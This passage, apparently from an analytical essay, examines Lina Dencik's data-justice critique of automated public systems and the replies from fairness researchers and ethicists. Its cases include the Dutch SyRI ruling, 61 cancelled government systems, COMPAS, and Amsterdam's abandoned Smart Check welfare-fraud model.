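The claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, The Hague District Court explains that a government may interfere with private life to prevent fraud but must strike a fair balance. The state argued that the law contained enough safeguards. The judges disagreed because they found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and they declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

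The court did not challenge the system's purpose. OpenGlobalRights notes with some disappointment that the court accepted fraud detection as a "pressing social need". The court objected to the legislation "in its current form", so it might have allowed a more open system with better safeguards.

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero credit the victory in the SyRI case to coalitions between welfare and digital rights groups, and in her 2025 article Dencik presents it as a success for human rights. Both descriptions are fair. Lawyers, privacy campaigners, benefit claimants' representatives and a union worked on the case together, an alliance of the kind that Dencik had found missing among British activists in 2015. But they won with a right to private life, one of the individual rights that she thinks can crowd out attention to poverty and racism, so the case also shows that a coalition can use an individual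 right effectively.

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero also count a challenge to an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions as a success. This looks premature, since the headline of the newspaper story they cite describes the department as "urged to reveal" the algorithm.

### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

Dencik's colleagues Redden, Brand and others looked for other cases where governments had changed course. *Automating Public Services* (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts and campaigners for examples and searched news stories and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

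Thirty-one of the systems were already in use when governments stopped them. Nine had reached a pilot or test, three were still in development, and the other 18 cases were bans or moratoria that appeared to come before any use. Policing and law accounted for 32 cases, and welfare fraud for 12. The researchers recorded every reason they found, so one system can appear in several rows of the table.

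| Reason | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |

Public pressure evidently matters, but the figures do not measure how often it works. Redden and colleagues had no comparison group of systems that survived protest, and their search favoured cancellations that attracted publicity. It can also be hard to tell why a system was cancelled. When the Los Angeles police gave up the crime-prediction program PredPol in 2020, they blamed financial constraints during the pandemic. Redden recounts that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that had investigated the program, credited years of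 organising.

The top row of the table is awkward for Dencik because governments cited poor performance more than twice as often as concerns about privacy or fairness. Campaigners can more easily defeat a system that doesn't work, but objections based on performance will weaken whenever a newer system performs well.

Some activists want to go further and refuse such systems on principle. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero describe an abolitionist approach in which groups such as Stop LAPD Spying and Data for Black Lives call on governments to stop funding data systems that measure and profile people, and to invest the money in communities. Stop LAPD Spying also developed "algorithmic ecology", a way of mapping the ideologies, institutions and daily operations behind an algorithm, and the communities it affects, so that campaigners can target the institutions.

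This is a clear answer about predictive policing, but it offers little guidance on which other systems deserve the same treatment. Redden and colleagues are milder. They say they do not want to discourage innovation and that better use of data can improve public services. Dencik herself wants people to be able to refuse a system, which is compatible with keeping some systems.

### Data justice unionism

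Dencik proposed "data justice unionism" in a 2021 book chapter, arguing that unions should connect digital rights with social and economic rights and build coalitions with other movements. Dencik and Brand have studied Royal Mail's tracking of postal workers. In a case like this, a data right might let a worker see the records from a tracking device. A union following Dencik's approach would also bargain over the length of the routes, the targets and whether the company should track workers at all. FNV's part in the SyRI case comes close to this broader aim, because a union used its influence in a dispute about welfare.

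Drawing on *What do data rights do for workers?*, her 2024 study with Brand and Murphy, Dencik reports that unions have demanded data rights to protect workers from misuse of technology and to gain more control over their work. Many unions in Europe and elsewhere are now turning to broader organising to strengthen workers' voice. This shift does not by itself show that broader organising gets better results.

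Dencik relies on research by Doellgast and colleagues for evidence of results. She reports that workplaces are much better equipped to deal with these problems where employees have works councils or legal rights to share in decisions, as is common in Germany and Sweden. These are strong legal institutions as well as products of collective action, so a union in a country without them would need to win new laws, and organising alone might not be enough.

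Collective bargaining would not remove conflicts among workers either. According to *AI Inequalities at Work*, Royal Mail's technology helped "manage out" older staff who struggled with the faster pace, and managers set routes and targets to suit younger bodies. A union negotiating those routes and targets would have to decide whose pace to base them on.

### What can governance do now?

Dencik has become more doubtful that good proposals for governing AI will be heard. In 2025 Linnet Taylor, her co-author on company ethics, and other colleagues proposed benchmarks for just data governance, covering public goods, inclusion, accountability and global responsibility. Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, welcomed them as an ambitious vision. But she argued that powerful interests were openly consolidating to advance AI without restraint and were sidelining governance,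 especially plans that gave the public more control or a way to refuse AI. She concluded that benchmarks can be meaningful only if they take account of these politics and connect to political mobilisation.

It is a sensible warning about a list of principles with no force behind it, and it resembles her earlier complaint about company ethics. It applies equally to her own programme, which also depends on movements that may not be strong enough. In *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*, Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) replied to Dencik and other commentators by asking whether the "AI wars" had made data governance obsolete, and considered the arguments for contesting its capture.

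Dencik's most practical recent work is *AI Inequalities at Work* (March 2025), a review of research that she and three colleagues wrote for TUC Cymru, the Welsh arm of the Trades Union Congress. It covers age, sex, disability, ethnicity and minority languages. Dencik and her colleagues found that already advantaged people tend to receive most of the benefits of AI at work, while disadvantaged workers face more of the harm. In one example, an American applicant in his 40s could not finish an online job application because the menu of graduation years began in 1995. A later audit might have missed this, because the system never recorded an application.

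The evidence on age is mixed. Young workers are more exposed to software that directs and ranks them, but a study of call centres found that AI assistance particularly helped new and less skilled staff. In a 2024 survey of 25,000 working adults, 71% of men and 59% of women aged 18 to 24 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 42% and 34% of those aged 55 to 65. The review also cites a Swedish experiment with 6,000 invented résumés, in which employers responded less often to older applicants. The experiment did not test any AI, but hiring software might copy this discrimination. Much of the other research predates the AI agents that can now carry out a day's work, so it may understate both the gains and the losses.

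Dencik and colleagues observe that unions and others have mostly asked for transparency and safeguards to limit harm after employers have introduced a system. They recommend acting earlier, through stricter regulation, ways to refuse AI, and more decision-making power for workers, especially those whom AI is most likely to harm. They also advise against a single policy for all workers, because the effects vary so much with age and circumstances.

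These recommendations are not yet normal practice in Britain. In July 2026 the TUC (2026) still described the "routine exclusion of workers" from decisions about technology that changes their jobs. The TUC's case for including workers is partly commercial, because they can spot unreliable systems and judge where new technology would be useful. Employers may accept that argument more readily than a demand that workers have the power to say no.

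## How do fairness researchers and ethicists answer?

The most developed answers to arguments like Dencik's respond to other critics. Lawyers and philosophers have defended ethics against the charge that companies' misuse has made it worthless, and computer scientists have defended fairness research against the charge that it takes an unjust society for granted. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, cites Taylor and Dencik's article on company ethics but agrees with them.

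### Criticism from inside the field

Fairness researchers can reply that they already make this criticism of themselves. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which Dencik cites, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues named five traps for researchers who treat fairness as a property of software alone:

- Framing trap: testing the software but leaving out the people and institutions that act on its results.
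- Portability trap: moving a tool from one social setting to another where it may mislead or do harm.
- Formalism trap: taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness, which depends on context and which people dispute.
- Ripple effect trap: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- Solutionism trap: failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

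Several objections to hiring software fit this list. A vendor that applies an American rule of thumb in Britain has fallen into the portability trap. The hiring study that Dencik co-wrote appeared at the same conference as the five traps, a year later, so the field gave her criticism a hearing. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reports that the conference has since devoted whole streams to its own values, governance and sponsorship. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) criticises "algorithmic reformism", the habit of fine-tuning algorithms while ignoring the economic power of large technology companies. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that the only way to prevent discrimination is to look at its deeper causes. Weerts still finds it a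 difficult question whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

This reply shows that many researchers are not naive, but it does not answer Dencik's main complaint about fairness work, which is about what companies and policymakers take from it. A vendor can adopt a metric from one conference paper and ignore the warnings in another. Phan and colleagues add that people who work on AI ethics often depend financially on the companies they want to hold to account, a problem that Taylor and Dencik had also described.

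### Does misuse discredit ethics?

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that technology companies use the word "ethics" to support self-regulation, but warns that the backlash has led to "ethics bashing", which trivialises moral philosophy by reducing it to ethics boards and self-governance schemes. According to an abstract published by the University of Toronto, this attitude comes from three misunderstandings. Critics see philosophy as an alternative to law and political organising, assume that a method open to abuse must be flawed in itself, and dismiss moral philosophy as an ivory-tower activity.

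The argument is strong because critics of technology companies rely on moral claims too. Someone who says that Palantir should not work for certain clients has to explain why the work is wrong and why the state's reasons for wanting it are not good enough. A critic who gave up moral reasoning because companies misuse it could not do this.

Dencik can accept nearly all of this answer. She and Taylor cite Bietti, aim their criticism at industry, and want ethical reflection to start before a company has decided what to do. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, offers a useful way to settle the dispute by separating ethics as an academic subject from ethics as technologists practise it. Green concludes that "both sides are, within their own terms, correct", but warns that defending the academic subject can become an undeserved defence of the practice.

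Van Maanen goes further than Dencik and partly blames the kind of ethics that academics produce. Many academics write lists of principles that a company can adopt without changing its business. Van Maanen draws on Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research ethics in the 1970s. Its members usually agreed about what to do in particular cases and disagreed only when they turned to moral theory. Van Maanen would therefore replace lists of principles with close study of particular technologies, starting with who does what to whom and for whose benefit. Van Maanen also recommends calling this work "politics", arguing that companies would find that label harder to exploit. That seems optimistic, since a company can hold a public consultation as easily as publish a code.

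Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, are more hopeful about ethics. They agree that companies set up ethics boards to prevent or weaken regulation, but they argue that ethics and law need not compete for control. Law can restrain powerful companies that narrow people's choices, and ethics can provide grounds for questioning the law in turn, as a "critical best friend" to regulation. Their model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation have long influenced each other. They also examine Quebec's Bill 29, a proposal to make computing part of the licensed profession of engineering.

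Licensing could address one of Taylor and Dencik's complaints, that professional codes place duties on data scientists but few on their employers. A professional body might support an engineer who refused an order, and a company legally required to use licensed engineers could replace the objector only with another licensed engineer. But engineers would probably write the rules, and the affected workers or benefit claimants would still have no vote. Van Maanen objects that Delacroix and Wagner overemphasize cooperation, when people sometimes need to say no.

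Self-driving cars show how far apart the two positions are. Delacroix and Wagner complain that the public debates whom a car should hit in an accident, when it should ask why Uber is allowed to test poorly developed cars on public roads. Taylor and Dencik ask whether people want a world of cars at all. A regulator could deal with Uber's testing, but this broader question is much harder to hand to one.

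In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) worries instead that criticism of AI can hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Dencik would probably ask who "we" are, since a warehouse worker has had far less influence over such a system than the company that bought it.

### Four uses for computing

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues answer the charge that fairness research leaves injustice in place. They accept that it can. For example, a program that equalises college offers might become a substitute for improving schools in poor districts. But they argue that computing can support wider reform in four ways.

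Researchers can use fairness measurements to diagnose harm. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial facial analysis systems performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their systems, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict or ban facial recognition. The risk is that people start to treat the measurement as a target, as some employers have done with the four-fifths rule.

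Computing also forces people to state their goals exactly. In an invented example, a city can afford one subsidy to protect a household from financial ruin. The subsidy would cut household A's risk of ruin from 40% to 10%, or household B's from 90% to 80%. Helping A gives the lower expected number of ruined households, 1.0 rather than 1.2, but helping B lowers the highest risk that any household faces. Abebe and colleagues describe research in which these two goals sometimes ranked households in exactly the opposite order. A programmer has to choose between the goals explicitly, so other people can dispute the choice.

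Computer scientists can also show where technology will fail. When US immigration officials planned to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society, experts told them that no computational method could measure this reliably. The officials later abandoned the plan. Finally, an algorithm can draw attention to an old problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about poverty, but Abebe and colleagues think more people read it because it approached poverty through technology.

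Dencik also sees a place for technical work that protects communities, so she has little reason to oppose any of these uses. But her work suggests that writing down a goal makes it easier to challenge only for people who can see it and have some power over it. Job applicants, for example, had no part in Pymetrics's discussions with employers about who counts as a high performer. Abebe and colleagues concede that such decisions may not be open or inclusive.

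They also report a warning from the sociologist Kevin Haggerty about basing criticism on technical failure. Writing about campaigns against CCTV, he wondered whether critics who complain that surveillance doesn't work would be thrilled if it did.

### From fair decisions to fair structures

Another answer is to change what fairness researchers study. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) starts from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend if released before trial. In 2016 ProPublica journalists studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk." The company that made COMPAS replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white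 defendants with that label reoffended at similar rates.

Each side had a reasonable idea of fairness, but an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. These invented figures show why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
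| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

Each label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless member of group A is three times as likely to receive the high-risk label as a harmless member of the other group. Adjusting the tool to equalise those errors would make the same label mean different things in each group.

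Green calls this debate "formal" fairness because it is limited to the moment of decision. Even a perfect tool would detain more Black defendants, since discrimination in housing, schooling and policing has left them at higher risk of arrest and crime. Green instead proposes "substantive" fairness, which starts with whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision worsens it. If neither is true, an ordinary fairness metric may be enough.

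If the answer to either question is yes, reformers should work on what happens before and after the prediction. Better access to education, welfare and housing could reduce the difference in risk between the groups. Courts could also make a high-risk label less damaging by detaining fewer people or offering support. Some American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they saw no rise in reoffending. Green considers these reforms first and only then asks whether an algorithm would help, for instance by clearing old criminal records automatically.

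"Escaping" the impossibility overstates what Green's approach can do. A judge deciding a defendant's case tomorrow would still face the same mathematical constraint, although lower stakes would make each mistake less harmful. Green's position is otherwise very close to Dencik's. Green calls for democratic decisions about whether to use algorithms at all, and gives communities and social movements a central role. Green concedes a great deal in defending fairness research this way, because the usual metrics would play only a small part in high-stakes decisions.

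### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, try to bring structural injustice into the assessment of individual algorithms. They compare two imaginary police systems. One uses historical crime data to forecast where crime will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to locate violent crimes that people have just reported. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more wrongful stops. Loi and colleagues think the forecasts would seem less fair even if both systems made errors at the same rate.

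They explain the difference with a counterfactual test. An assessor identifies what makes a piece of evidence useful and checks whether this is part of an injustice. If so, the assessor asks whether the evidence would still be useful in a similar society without that injustice. Past crime in a poor neighbourhood helps to predict future crime partly because segregation and lack of investment have concentrated poverty there, so forecasts based on it fail the test. Camera footage passes because it would show who committed a crime even in a just society. Crime data about a crowded railway station can also pass, since crowds attract pickpockets anywhere.

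Loi and colleagues say that authorities should be more cautious about punishing or restricting people based on evidence that fails the test, though the test does not forbid any use outright. In pretrial decisions, this would count against using a defendant's address, employment status or earlier arrests, but probably not against using a credible threat made during the alleged crime. Failing the test is an additional reason to use the evidence to support people. For example, a city could respond to crime data that fails the test with better street lighting or community mediation.

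This meets part of Dencik's objection. Unlike most fairness metrics, the test can count against a perfectly accurate tool because of the history behind its data. But it does not settle what the system should be for. A city full of police cameras passes the test, and Loi and colleagues expressly set aside privacy, legitimacy and community consent, which Dencik would raise first. Whether a measure counts as punishment or support also depends on who decides. Loi and colleagues suggest that extra police officers might count as supportive if they act like helpful neighbours, and a police department could easily describe its patrols that way.

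### Amsterdam's fair welfare algorithm

Amsterdam put many of these ideas into practice. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications should go to investigators. The city gave the model and its test results to journalists from MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center published their account in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

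Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them better. Its data scientists trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits, left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace.

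The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that how unfair it looked depended on the metric.

| What the metric measures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
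| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

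To debias the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among people whose applications had been sound, they did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

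The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra investigations, which probably came from setting the risk threshold too low, but not the reversal. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the figures on bias.

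Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that the work cost roughly €500,000, and the consultancy Deloitte received another €35,000.

Supporters of fairness testing can say that it worked. The city measured the harm, published what it was doing and stopped before the system became permanent. It also tested its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city now relies on those caseworkers again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept bias.

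Dencik's side can point to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The city first consulted it in autumn 2021 and removed age and some other variables in response to its comments. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that the system affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued for another 20 months and stopped only when the system performed badly on the city's own metrics. If the pilot's results had been good, the city might well have kept the system despite the council's objections.

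The case fits her argument imperfectly, because Smart Check came from a public body that invited criticism and acted on some of it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has also said it will not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised that the caseworkers were biased, because the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Green recommends supportive uses like this, as do Loi and colleagues, and Amsterdam could try this one without waiting for new laws. Reducing the consequences of mistakes on an application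 would be harder. A city spokesperson told the journalists that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".
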